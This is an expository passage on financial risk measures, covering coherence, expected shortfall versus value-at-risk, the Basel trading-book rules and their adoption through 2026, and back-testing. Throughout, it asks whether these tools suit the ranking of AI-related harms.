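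Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES is subadditive for any pair of losses. In the worst 5% of outcomes for the pair, each loan's average loss can't be higher than its average in its own worst 5%. Adding the two averages shows that the pair's ES can't exceed the sum of the two loans' ES.

Föllmer and Weber point out that VaR is subadditive at the confidence levels banks use when losses follow a normal distribution. It isn't subadditive when two events are each too rare to affect VaR but together are common enough to do so. A list of rare AI disasters can easily fit this pattern. If ten independent hazards each have a 0.9% chance of happening within a year, each has a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one happens is about 8.6%. An assessor who drops every hazard below 1% would miss this combined risk.

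The probability that harm exceeds a fixed threshold is not subadditive either. If a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, an AI system certain to kill 600,000 people has a catastrophe probability of zero, and so does a second system certain to kill another 600,000. Together they would kill 1.2 million people, so their combined probability of catastrophe is one.

Ranking by likelihood is easier to defend when each harm either happens or doesn't, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Majumdar and Pavone accept limits on the probability that a robot collides with obstacles, but object to such limits where the costs can vary in size. Probability also fails translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but this is a weak criticism, since those axioms are about amounts of money and a probability can't exceed one.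 The two harms of 60 are a better reason for concern, because an assessor could miss them in practice.

### The worst of several models

A coherent measure can also be written as the largest expected loss over a set of probability models, where a model is one assignment of probabilities to all the outcomes:

ρ(L) = the largest value of E_Q[L], over all models Q in the set

Here E_Q[L] is the average loss if model Q is right. Mathematicians call this formula the dual form. Each coherent measure has its own set of models, and any set of models gives a coherent measure.

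The set for ES depends on the confidence level α. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (Herdegen and Munari, 2023) shows that the set contains every model that makes no outcome more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it was originally. The limit is 20 times at the 95% level and 100 times at the 99% level.

This gives the same figures as before. For one loan, the chance of default rises from 4% to 80% under the most pessimistic model allowed, so the expected loss is 80. For two loans, the chance of a double default rises from 0.16% to 3.2%, and the remaining 96.8% goes to a single default, so the expected loss is 3.2% × 200 + 96.8% × 100 = 103.2. For risk B at the 99% level, the chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 50%, which gives an expected loss of $50 billion. Ranking risks by 99% ES therefore means ranking them by expected harm after multiplying the chance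 of the worst outcomes by up to a hundred.

The dual form also explains subadditivity. Suppose two experts disagree about a fraud and a blackout, each of which would cost $1 billion. One expert gives the fraud a 10% chance and the blackout 1%, and the other gives the reverse. The worst expected loss is $100 million for each event alone but only $110 million for the two together, because the total has to use one expert's model for both events, while the separate figures can use different experts' models.

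When experts dispute the probabilities, assessors can use the dual form without agreeing on one distribution. They can put every model that a reasonable expert defends into the set and take the largest expected harm that any of them gives. Föllmer and Weber connect this with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities are unavailable or don't make sense. In the extreme case, each model in the set puts all its probability on a single scenario. The measure is then the largest loss on a list of stress scenarios, and nobody needs to say how likely any of them is. Artzner and colleagues show that scenario-based methods can provide coherent measures quite generally.

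A coherent risk measure can still use a badly chosen set of scenarios, such as the mild ones in UBS's stress tests. ES only adjusts the probabilities in the original model, so it gives no weight to a disaster that the model leaves out. If the model gives a disaster a one-in-a-million chance, the 99% ES raises that to at most one in 10,000, and the true probability could be higher.

### Other coherent measures

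Expected harm and maximum loss are also coherent. The set for expected harm contains only the original model, while the set for maximum loss contains every model that uses the same possible outcomes. ES equals expected harm at a confidence level of 0% and rises toward the maximum loss as the level approaches 100%. All three measures rank B above A.

Coherence is therefore a reason against using VaR, but not a reason to prefer ES to other coherent measures. Multiplying the probability of each AI risk by its severity already gives a coherent measure. Preferring ES to that measure requires a further reason to give extra weight to the tail.

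Majumdar and Pavone offer such a reason. They object to expected harm by asking whether passengers would be happy to hear that their self-driving car doesn't crash on average. They also reject the maximum loss, because a car that must never crash could never be driven. These are good objections to the two extremes, but they concern how cautious to be. Many coherent measures lie between expected harm and the maximum loss, including ES at many confidence levels.

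Other researchers have started from different axioms and reached different answers. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) combines economic axioms with a statistical condition that helps in checking forecasts against results. Only two kinds of measure satisfy all of these requirements, the expected loss and the "median shortfall" (the median of the losses in the tail). Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall for bank capital. But the median of the worst 1% of outcomes is the same as VaR at the 99.5% level, so it still doesn't reflect the size of any loss with a probability below 0.5%.

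*An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) gives four axioms that only expected shortfall satisfies. The first, monotonicity, requires that a position that always loses at least as much as another be measured as at least as risky. The second requires that measured risk depend only on the probability of each size of loss. The third, "prudence", requires that increasingly accurate approximations of a loss not end up understating its risk. The fourth, "no reward for concentration", is the most important. It assumes some stress event, such as a financial crisis, and requires that if two positions both have their largest losses in that event, their combined risk equal the sum of their separate risks, with no discount for holding them together.

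Wang and Zitikis found an example in the daily returns of three American stock indices in 2009. The largest losses on all three came on the same six trading days out of 252, or about 2.4%. On those days, diversification would not have protected a bank that held all three. An ES set at that level gives such a bank no discount for diversification, though most other coherent measures would.

A government might want the same rule for AI. If a single failure could disrupt hospitals, banks and power stations at once, the government should not treat the risk as smaller because it lists three kinds of harm instead of one. However, Wang and Zitikis designed their fourth axiom for setting capital for bank portfolios, and they say that regulators who disagree with the axioms should reconsider ES.

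Their result also depends on banks being able to make profits. Expected loss already satisfies "no reward for concentration", since the expected loss of a combined portfolio is the sum of the expected losses of its parts. It fails only prudence, because of very large, very unlikely gains. Consider a bet that wins $1 million with a chance of one in a million, then one that wins $1 billion with a chance of one in a billion, and so on. The average gain is always $1, although the chance of winning anything shrinks toward zero. A list of AI harms contains no such gains. If every outcome is a loss or zero, expected harm satisfies all four axioms, and the argument is no longer a reason to prefer ES.

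### Harm outside the tail

ES ignores everything outside the tail. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 100. Otherwise, the first causes no harm and the second causes harm of 50. The worst 1% of outcomes is a harm of 100 for both, so both have a 99% ES of 100, yet their expected harms are 1 and 50.5. A ranking by 99% ES would treat them as equally bad, even though the second injures people every year and the first almost never does.

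This follows from the definition of a tail risk measure. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a measure that gives the same result for any two costs with the same tail. Raising the confidence level makes the problem worse because the measure then ignores even more of the ordinary outcomes.

Mixing ES at several levels solves this problem. An equal mixture of expected harm and 99% ES gives 50.5 for the first system and 75.25 for the second. It also keeps B far above A, at $25.25 billion against $6.5 million. Such mixtures, called spectral or distortion risk measures, are coherent and never give a larger loss less weight than a smaller one. The axioms don't determine the proportions, so an assessor has to decide how much an ordinary year matters compared with a terrible one.

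Mixtures don't solve every problem with ES. Majumdar and Pavone describe another, which arises when people measure the same risk more than once. Take the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes, which is ES at a level of one-third, and suppose there are two equally likely states of the world next year. In the first, a system has an even chance of causing harm of 40 or none. In the second, it is certain to cause harm of 30. Whichever state comes about, next year's ES will be 30:

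- In the first state, the worst two-thirds of outcomes average (1/2 × 40 + 1/6 × 0)/(2/3) = 30.
- In the second state, every outcome is 30.

But today's ES is 33.75, because the worst two-thirds of all outcomes include every harm of 40 and none of the zeros. A regulator with a limit of 32 would reject the system today while knowing it is certain to pass next year. Expected harm doesn't have this problem, since today's figure is the average of next year's possible figures. Majumdar and Pavone solve the problem by applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, but they concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

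### Deaths and lost institutions

All of this assumes that harm is an amount of money. Majumdar and Pavone state this assumption as their starting axiom. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, from fuel to crashes, and they define risk as the size of that deposit. They then argue for the four coherence axioms and two more, under which two costs that always rise and fall together get no discount for diversification, and two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

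The axioms are plausible when a deposit of money can cover the losses. It can't cover deaths or the loss of something like a working court system, so for those harms each axiom has to be defended in some other way.

Monotonicity requires the fewest assumptions of the coherence axioms. If one AI system does at least as much damage as another in every outcome, it is at least as risky, whatever the damage consists of.

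Translation invariance can still hold arithmetically for a measure that counts deaths, because an extra thousand certain deaths can add a thousand to the total. But in banking the axiom also means that setting money aside cancels the risk, and no reserve can cancel a death. Föllmer and Weber discuss measures that drop this axiom. These measures keep monotonicity and the condition that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the riskier of the two, which is enough to favor diversification. Such a measure can rank risks without determining how much money would make any of them acceptable.

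Positive homogeneity is doubtful even for banks. It implies that an acceptable position would still be acceptable if it were a million times larger, which Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. It is more doubtful when the losses are deaths. Ten times as many casualties may be more than ten times as bad if hospitals can treat only the first few thousand. Someone who cares about humanity's future may also think that killing everyone is much more than twice as bad as killing half, because the surviving half could rebuild.

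Convex risk measures drop positive homogeneity and keep the preference for diversification. In their dual form, each probability model carries a penalty, which is smaller the more seriously one takes the model:

ρ(L) = the largest value of E_Q[L] − penalty(Q), over all models Q

Suppose a mainstream model gives an accident a 0.1% chance and has no penalty, while a pessimistic model gives it a 10% chance and has a penalty of $1 billion. The measured risk is the higher of the two models' expected losses after subtracting any penalty. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the pessimistic model's expected loss is $100 million, which falls below zero after the penalty, so the measured risk is the mainstream model's $1 million. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the mainstream model's expected loss is $100 million and the pessimistic model's is $10 billion, or $9 billion after the penalty.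 The measured risk is then $9 billion, which is 9,000 times as high for a loss 100 times as large.

A measure like this suits arguments about AI in which a minority of experts expects catastrophe, because their view dominates the assessment of large risks without affecting that of small ones. A plain coherent measure can't do this, because a model is either in the set or out of it. A single alarmed expert's model, once included, counts in full at every scale. But someone has to choose the penalties, and experts who disagree about the probabilities may well disagree about the penalties too.

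The best-known convex measure, the entropic risk measure, needs only one such choice. It is ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)], where a larger γ means more caution. As γ rises from zero to infinity, the measure rises from the expected loss to the maximum loss. For risk B, with losses in billions of dollars and γ = 0.01, it is about $0.86 billion, somewhat above the expected harm of $0.5 billion. If B's loss were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, it would be about $471 billion, roughly 550 times as much.

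Subadditivity raises a different problem, because the axiom is about the sum of two harms, and two disasters at once can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, a cyberattack might shut hospitals during an epidemic. This doesn't contradict the axiom, but an assessor needs to treat the combination as a separate risk instead of adding the two harms. Combining can add danger even in banking, because after two banks merge, losses that would have ruined only one of them can ruin both.

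Majumdar and Pavone question whether subadditivity suits some of their own applications. A humanoid robot, for example, may have to keep its body upright and its gaze on a target. It can't do one without the other, so comparing the risk of both with the risk of each alone has no clear meaning. They suggest that the axiom belongs to higher-level decisions, where someone can choose how to spread the risk. A government makes such a decision when it decides how many hospitals should depend on the same AI model.

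Lost institutions pose a further difficulty because there may be no unit for measuring their loss. Suppose assessors can agree only that some outcomes are minor, some serious and some catastrophic. In the worst 1% of cases, one risk always has a serious outcome, while another is equally likely to have a minor or a catastrophic one. If the three grades count as 1, 2 and 3, the two risks have the same 99% ES. The second risk has a much higher ES if the grades count as 1, 10 and 1,000, and the first has a higher ES if they count as 1, 9 and 10, though all three scales fit the order the assessors agreed on.

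Expected harm has the same difficulty because it is also an average, but VaR and likelihood avoid it. Changing the numbers assigned to the severity grades, without changing their order, affects neither which grade is at the 99th percentile nor the chance of an outcome that is at least serious. Wang and Zitikis note that some of the axioms that select VaR rest on properties of this kind, in which the measure behaves predictably when the losses are transformed. Replacing a ranking by likelihood with one by ES therefore requires first specifying how many serious outcomes are as bad as one catastrophe.

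## What bank regulators changed and what they kept

Acerbi and Tasche made their case for expected shortfall (ES) in 2001 and 2002, but the Basel Committee did not propose using it until 2012. The Committee gave the same reason as premise 2 for replacing value-at-risk (VaR) with ES, that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. But it made several other changes at the same time, and some of them affect how much capital a bank needs much more than the switch to ES does.

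### From stressed VaR to expected shortfall

The Committee's first response to the crisis kept VaR and changed the data. In July 2009, in a package known as Basel 2.5, it told banks to calculate a second, "stressed" VaR, which was the 99% VaR of their current holdings if prices moved as they had in a year of severe financial stress. Banks multiplied both the ordinary and the stressed figure by at least three and added the results. Stressed VaR stays high even after several calm years, so it dealt with the largest error in the banks' figures from 2007. It still did not measure how far losses go beyond the 99th percentile.

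The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later wrote that it had recognized in 2009 that these revisions were incomplete. It therefore began a longer project, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. (A bank's trading book holds what it plans to trade, as opposed to the loans it plans to keep.) In May 2012 the Committee proposed moving from VaR to ES, which it said "better captures 'tail risk'". In 2013 it settled on a 97.5% confidence level and explained that ES accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses above that level. It issued a final standard in January 2016 and a revised one in January 2019.

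So premise 2 is right about why the Committee changed the measure. The Committee made the rest of the package for separate reasons. It based capital on stressed markets because banks need capital most in a crisis, and it lengthened the time horizon because banks had been unable to sell their positions within ten days. It could have made both changes and kept VaR.

### How much difference the measure makes

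When the Committee replaced VaR with ES, it also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. If losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the two changes almost cancel out. The ES of such a distribution is:

ES at level α = φ(z)/(1 − α) standard deviations

Here z is the percentile at level α, in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. At the 97.5% level, z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584, so ES is 0.0584/0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations, which is close to the 99% VaR of 2.33.

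The two measures differ more when the tail is heavier. The table compares them for the normal distribution and several others, including the exponential and Pareto distributions from the earlier example.

| Loss distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 standard deviations | 2.34 standard deviations | 0.5% |
| Exponential | $10 million | $10.2 million | 2% |
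| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 2.62 standard deviations | 2.91 standard deviations | 11% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | $10 million | $12.6 million | 26% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | $10 million | $47.8 million | 378% |

A bank with thin-tailed losses therefore needs about as much capital as before, while a bank with very heavy-tailed losses needs several times as much. For the trader who sells crash insurance, the original position has a 99% VaR of a $1 million profit, but under the new measure, 97.5% ES, it shows a $59 million loss. This is smaller than the 99% ES, a $149 million loss, because the worst 2.5% of months include a larger share of months without a crash.

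The same reasoning applies to a list of AI risks. If their loss distributions all had the same shape and differed only in scale, VaR and ES would rank them in the same order. Switching to ES changes the ranking only if some risks have heavier tails than others, and an assessor has to know which ones.

### Stress periods and slow markets

Banks that want to use their own models must follow the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (MAR33), a chapter of its rulebook. The current version took effect in January 2023. It requires a bank to calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) every day, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses a model.

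The bank must base this ES on the 12 months in which its current holdings would have lost the most, and it must search at least as far back as 2007. Many of the prices and rates that affect a modern portfolio, which regulators call risk factors, have no records that old. The bank therefore calculates the stressed figure from a smaller set of risk factors with long histories and scales it up:

ES for capital = stressed ES, smaller set × (current ES, full set ÷ current ES, smaller set)

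Suppose the smaller set gives an ES of $300 million in the stress period and $100 million today, while the full set gives $120 million today. The ES for capital is then $300 million multiplied by the ratio of today's two figures (120/100), or $360 million. If the ratio is below one, it counts as one, and the smaller set's ES must average at least 75% of the full set's.

The bank must also allow for the time it needs to sell or hedge a position in a stressed market. Under MAR33, the ten-day horizon from the 1996 rules still applies to the shares of large companies and to interest rates in major currencies. The horizon is 40 days for the credit spreads of companies with good ratings, 60 days for those of companies with poor ratings, and 120 days for the volatility of credit spreads.

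A bank lengthens the horizon by scaling up its ten-day ES. When all the risk comes from one factor, this means multiplying by the square root of the number of ten-day periods, so the figure doubles for a 40-day horizon and rises by a factor of about 3.5 for 120 days. The square root is correct if price movements in successive periods are independent. In a crisis, one fall often leads to another, so the true figure may be higher.

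An example shows how much each change matters. Suppose a bank holds well-rated corporate bonds. Movements in their credit spreads give the holding a ten-day standard deviation of $1 million on the past year's data and $3 million on data from the worst year since 2007. Losses are normal and the holding stays the same. Leaving out separate charges for default, the bank needs this much capital:

| Rules | Calculation, in $ million | Capital |
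|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3 × 2.33 | $7.0 million |
| 2009 | 3 × 2.33 + 3 × 6.98 | $27.9 million |
| MAR33 | 1.5 × 2 × 7.01 | $21.0 million |

In the last row, 7.01 is the stressed ES, the 2 comes from the 40-day horizon, and 1.5 is the multiplier that replaced three. If the Committee had kept 99% VaR but made every other change, the capital would be $20.9 million. With the Student's t distribution, it would be $23.6 million under VaR and $26.2 million under ES. With either distribution, the stress period and the longer horizon affect the capital far more than the choice of measure does. The largest increase came in 2009, when the Committee still used VaR.

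Stressed data include only crises that have already happened. If UBS had followed a similar rule in 2006, it would probably have found no earlier collapse in super senior slices of subprime debt, because the product was so new. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision said it remained skeptical that banks' models could capture the risks of securitized products. It decided that banks must use a standard formula for all of these products, instead of calculating ES with their own models. The decision covered the type of security that caused about half of UBS's write-downs.

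### Diversification and risks that banks cannot model

Mathematicians favored ES partly because it is subadditive, meaning that the ES of a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the ES of its parts. Combining risks can therefore lower the total, but the Committee lets banks count only part of that reduction. A bank first calculates one ES for all its risks together, so gains in one market can offset losses in another. It then calculates a separate ES for each of five classes of risk (interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads) and adds them up. Its capital requirement depends on the average of the two results.

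For instance, a bank might have an ES of $100 million on shares and $80 million on credit spreads, but only $130 million on both together. The average of $130 million and the $180 million sum of the separate figures is $155 million, so the bank gets half of the $50 million reduction in its model. The Committee reasoned that diversification benefits can disappear in times of stress. That is a judgment about the models' correlations and doesn't follow from the definition of ES.

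If a risk factor has too few reliable prices to model, the bank must leave it out of its ES and calculate a loss for it from a stress scenario. The scenario must be at least as cautious as a 97.5% ES in a stress period and allow at least 20 days for selling or hedging. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. For a $10 million bond, that is $10 million, as though the bond were certain to become worthless.

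Under this rule, a lack of data raises the capital requirement, and an AI assessor could take the same approach to harms without a track record. At UBS, a lack of data had the opposite effect, because the bank filled the gap with the stable price history of other AAA products. The rule also limits ES to risks for which a bank has enough prices to estimate a distribution, so the Committee does not use it for the least understood risks.

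### Where value-at-risk survives

Banks that calculate ES for capital still have to calculate a daily 99% VaR, because regulators use it for back-testing. If losses exceed VaR on too many days, regulators raise the multiplier on the ES-based part of the bank's capital requirement from 1.5 to as much as 2, which increases that part by up to a third. VaR kept this role largely because it is easier than ES to check against results, although statisticians dispute how much easier.

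VaR also determines the capital banks must hold in the trading book against default risk, which is the risk that a company or government whose bonds the bank holds fails to pay. MAR33 requires a 99.9% VaR over one year. The Basel formulas for ordinary loans, which sit in the banking book, aim at the same standard. The Committee wanted similar risks treated alike so that banks would not move assets between the two books to save capital.

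This part of the rules has the same defect that the Committee cited when it abandoned VaR elsewhere. Suppose a bank's only position is $1 billion of bonds from a company with a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank would recover nothing after a default. The 99.9% VaR is zero, because the chance of no default is 99.95%. The 99.9% ES is $500 million. The defect remains in real portfolios, although a VaR of zero is unlikely when there are many borrowers, and the Committee requires models to account for concentrated holdings.

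The Basel Committee concedes that standard back-testing cannot provide "robust direct validation" of the figure at this confidence level and horizon. Banks and supervisors must therefore rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests and on checking how the result changes under different assumptions. They must not limit these tests to events that have already happened.

Regulators are thus willing to use a tail estimate that they cannot verify directly, which weakens one objection to doing the same for AI. But the bank's estimate rests on a good deal of evidence, and few AI harms have comparable records. The Committee requires at least ten years of data for the correlations between defaults. Banks without an approved estimate of default probabilities also need at least five years of default history.

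### The end of operational-risk models

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or computer systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, lawsuits and power cuts. If a bank's AI system approved thousands of fraudulent payments, the bank would record an operational loss. Many AI harms are therefore more like operational losses than like changes in share prices.

Under the Basel rules of 2004, a bank could use its own model to estimate its one-year operational loss at the 99.9th percentile. The Basel Committee withdrew this option in December 2017 and replaced it with a standard formula. In March 2026, the three US federal banking agencies also proposed to remove the "advanced approaches", under which large banks use their own models for both credit and operational risk. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that the new operational-risk requirement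 would depend on a bank's volume of business. The requirement would be reduced for activities with lower losses, such as investment management, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

According to a summary by the consulting firm Forvis Mazars, the agencies abandoned the models because limited data and subjective estimates of tail losses under severe conditions made banks' capital requirements differ by more than their risks justified. Replacing VaR with ES would not have helped, because ES at the same confidence level depends on losses even further into the tail, where data are scarcer.

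This counts against premise 4, that the remedy carries over to AI. For the banking losses that look most like harm from AI, regulators stopped using models of the tail altogether. Their solution is also of little use for setting priorities. Business volume can determine how much capital a bank holds against all its operational losses together, but the bank can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on preventing fraud or on backup power. A bank still needs some other way to compare those risks, and so does anyone prioritizing AI harms.

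### Adoption by December 2026

Almost eleven years after the Committee issued the 2016 standard, several of the largest financial centers have yet to apply the new rules in full. Canada and Switzerland are among the countries that do. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, names a bank from each, Bank of Montreal and UBS, that already works under the new rules. (FRTB stands for the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book.)

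American banks still use VaR to calculate their capital for market risk. The federal agencies first proposed to replace it in 2023 as part of a wider set of capital rules, but dropped that version after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "significant backlash". Their new proposal of March 19, 2026 would still replace VaR. The Federal Reserve says the new measure, based on ES, "better accounts for tail risk", and that the proposal would add longer horizons for assets that are hard to sell. The market-risk rules would apply to the largest banks and to any other bank whose trading activity is more than $5 billion or at least 10% of its assets.

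The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes the proposal as implementing the Basel standards of 2017 and 2019, but the American version is easier on banks that use models. *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (Bautzer, 2026) reports a calculation by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, that the proposal reduces the rules' effect on those banks' capital by 59%. Pressure to soften the charge for risk factors that banks cannot model began earlier. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when the agencies made the 2023 proposal, said that his own redraft would have softened it (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed’s Barr*).

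*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out in May that the agencies had set no date for banks to comply. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as December 10.

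The European Union has been waiting for the United States. Its version of the rules was due to apply in full from January 2027, but on June 4, 2026 the European Commission adopted a temporary regime to cover January 2027 through the end of 2029. National governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto it. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls this a three-year delay. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, described "targeted and time-limited measures", which suggests temporary relief from the full requirements more than a postponement of all of them. She said European banks must be able to compete with foreign ones on equal terms, and did not question ES. The relief may become permanent, since *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission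 would start work on new rules later in the year.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to apply most of the rules from January 2027. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the part on internal models until January 2028. *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the regulator has since had trouble matching the American changes. Market-risk experts told Wilkes that many small differences in the American rules together give banks a stronger incentive to use models.

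Where the new rules apply, a bank can avoid calculating ES by choosing the standardized approach, in which regulators set the weights for each type of risk. Wood reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose it. One likely reason is the added cost of using a model. Every bank must calculate the standardized figure anyway, but a bank that uses a model must also get approval for each trading desk, pass regular tests and hold extra capital for the risks it cannot model. Risk managers expect the softer rules to increase the use of models only slightly, and only on a limited number of desks (Wilkes 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

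The Committee used a 97.5% ES to set the weights in the standardized approach, but a bank that applies those weights does not have to estimate the tail of its own losses.

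## Whether the tail can be estimated and checked

Premise 4, that the remedy carries over to AI, requires someone to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are and to check the estimate later. Banks have a trading result every working day to help with both. Yet in 2013, the mathematician Paul Embrechts of ETH Zürich argued that even banks could not properly back-test expected shortfall (ES), and that the Basel Committee should therefore keep value-at-risk (VaR). The trade magazine *Risk* reported his objection in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* (Carver, 2013).

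### Scoring a forecast

The objection came from a result about scoring rules, which penalize a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting 2009) shows how easily a scoring rule can reward the wrong forecaster. In its simulation, three forecasters predict the price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true average for the next day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician wins if the penalty is the squared error, but the pessimist wins narrowly if it is the absolute error, because that rule rewards the median, which for this asset is less than half the average.

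A quantity is "elicitable" if some scoring rule gives the best average score only to forecasters who report its true value. The average is elicitable because squared error is such a rule. The probability of an event is also elicitable, because it is the average of a variable that equals one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't.

VaR is elicitable too, under mild conditions. For a 99% VaR, the forecaster can be charged 1 cent for every dollar by which the forecast exceeds the loss, and 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast. Raising the forecast by a dollar then costs 1 cent if the loss turns out lower and saves 99 cents if it is higher. The expected cost and saving are equal when the chance of a higher loss is 1%, which is the definition of the 99% VaR.

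Gneiting proved that no scoring rule always gives the true ES the best expected score. Majumdar and Pavone's example shows why. It has two equally likely states of the world, and ES is 30 in each. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 30 would have the best expected score in either state. It would also have the best expected score for someone who thinks the two states are equally likely, since that person's expected score is the average of the two. But the correct ES for that person is 33.75, so the rule would give a wrong forecast the best expected score.

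Kou and Peng point out that when forecasts of a non-elicitable quantity disagree, nobody can tell which is best by comparing their errors, whatever measure of error they use.

### Back-testing expected shortfall

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models, not for testing a single one. Variance, like expected shortfall, isn't elicitable, but people still accept that it can be tested. Banks also back-test VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it, which doesn't use its elicitability.

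They then proposed three tests. One uses only two numbers a day, the forecast ES and the size of any loss beyond VaR. Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% ES of $10 million every day for 250 trading days. Losses should exceed the 97.5% VaR on about six of those days (2.5% of 250 is 6.25) and average $10 million when they do, for a total of $62.5 million. If the actual total is more than about 1.7 times that, or $106 million, the bank fails at the 5% level. This threshold hardly changed with the shape of the loss distribution, except when the tail was very heavy.

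Another test measures only the average size of the losses beyond VaR. In one simulation, the bank's model had the right 97.5% VaR but too thin a tail, because it used a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom when the true one had three. This test caught the error in 73% of simulated years, compared with 25% for the standard VaR test and 29% for the test based on total losses. All three tests had a false-alarm rate of about 4%. When the bank had the overall volatility right, the total-loss test detected a heavy tail less than 9% of the time.

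So Embrechts's objection was wrong about what is possible. But these tests depend on about half a dozen bad days a year, and on the assumption that those days provide some information about worse ones.

Gneiting helped to solve the problem that his result had raised. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel had proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that a scoring rule can reward the true VaR and ES if the forecaster reports both. This is plausible because ES is just an average once VaR is fixed, as Emmer, Kratz and Tasche had pointed out in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013). Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting then argued in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) that regulators should compare models instead of only testing them one at a time. They simulated two forecasts of a bank's results, one that used information about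 current conditions and one that always gave the long-run distribution. Ordinary back-tests tended to accept the second because it is right on average, even when the better-informed forecast was available. A test that compares the two forecasts' scores can tell them apart.

They also suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that a bank would have to show that its model beats the regulator's standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine works. Acerbi and Szekely doubted that joint elicitability would affect regulation at all. In a later paper, they showed that a back-test of ES can use an auxiliary VaR forecast and be little affected by small errors in it.

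*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses a simpler method. Because ES is the average of VaR over all higher confidence levels, the paper back-tests VaR at several of those levels together. An assessor of AI risks could similarly ask forecasters for the chance of more than a thousand deaths, more than a million and more than a billion. Each answer is an ordinary probability, so a scoring rule can evaluate it, and together the answers describe the tail.

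### What one extreme loss does to the estimate

A bank also has to calculate its ES from limited data. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) starts with 1,000 loss scenarios that the French bank Société Générale supplied for a portfolio of derivatives. The 99% VaR is $8.887 million, and the 99% ES is only about 5% higher, at $9.291 million.

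Adding one more scenario, a loss of $100 million, about doubles the ES, to $18 million, because the ES is roughly the average of the ten largest losses. The VaR only moves up to the next loss on the list, and would have moved just as far for an extra loss of $10 million. Cont and colleagues show that, in general, estimates of subadditive measures from historical data are sensitive to single extreme observations in a way that historical VaR isn't.

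VaR's stability is an advantage if the $100 million is a typing error, but no formula can determine whether it is. If it is a real loss, it is the most important item in the data, and a measure that barely reacts to it has the defect that ES was supposed to correct.

VaR is also less stable than it looks when people use it to choose positions. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) finds that, in many simple problems, minimizing VaR leads to a position whose measured risk can change greatly if the model is slightly wrong, while minimizing ES generally doesn't. For the trader who sells crash insurance, if the chance of a crash is 1.1% a month rather than 0.9%, the 99% VaR goes from a $1 million profit to a $299 million loss, while the 99% ES only rises from $269 million to $299 million.

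### How heavy a tail can be

In *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014) say that it is nearly impossible to estimate either VaR or ES accurately at high confidence levels. They quote a former employee of the British bank HBOS, who said the bank's outside adviser had estimated that a certain event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted an estimate of once in 10,000 years. The event happened a year and a half later.

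How much this matters for ES depends on the tail. Many catastrophic losses roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of losing more than x falls in proportion to 1/x^a. The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. In the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a minimum loss of m:

VaR at level u = m × (1 − u)^(−1/a)

Averaging this over all levels above α gives:

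ES at level α = a/(a − 1) × VaR at level α, if a is greater than 1

*Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) shows that other power-law tails approach the same ratio as the confidence level rises.

| Tail index | A loss ten times as large is less likely by a factor of | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 |
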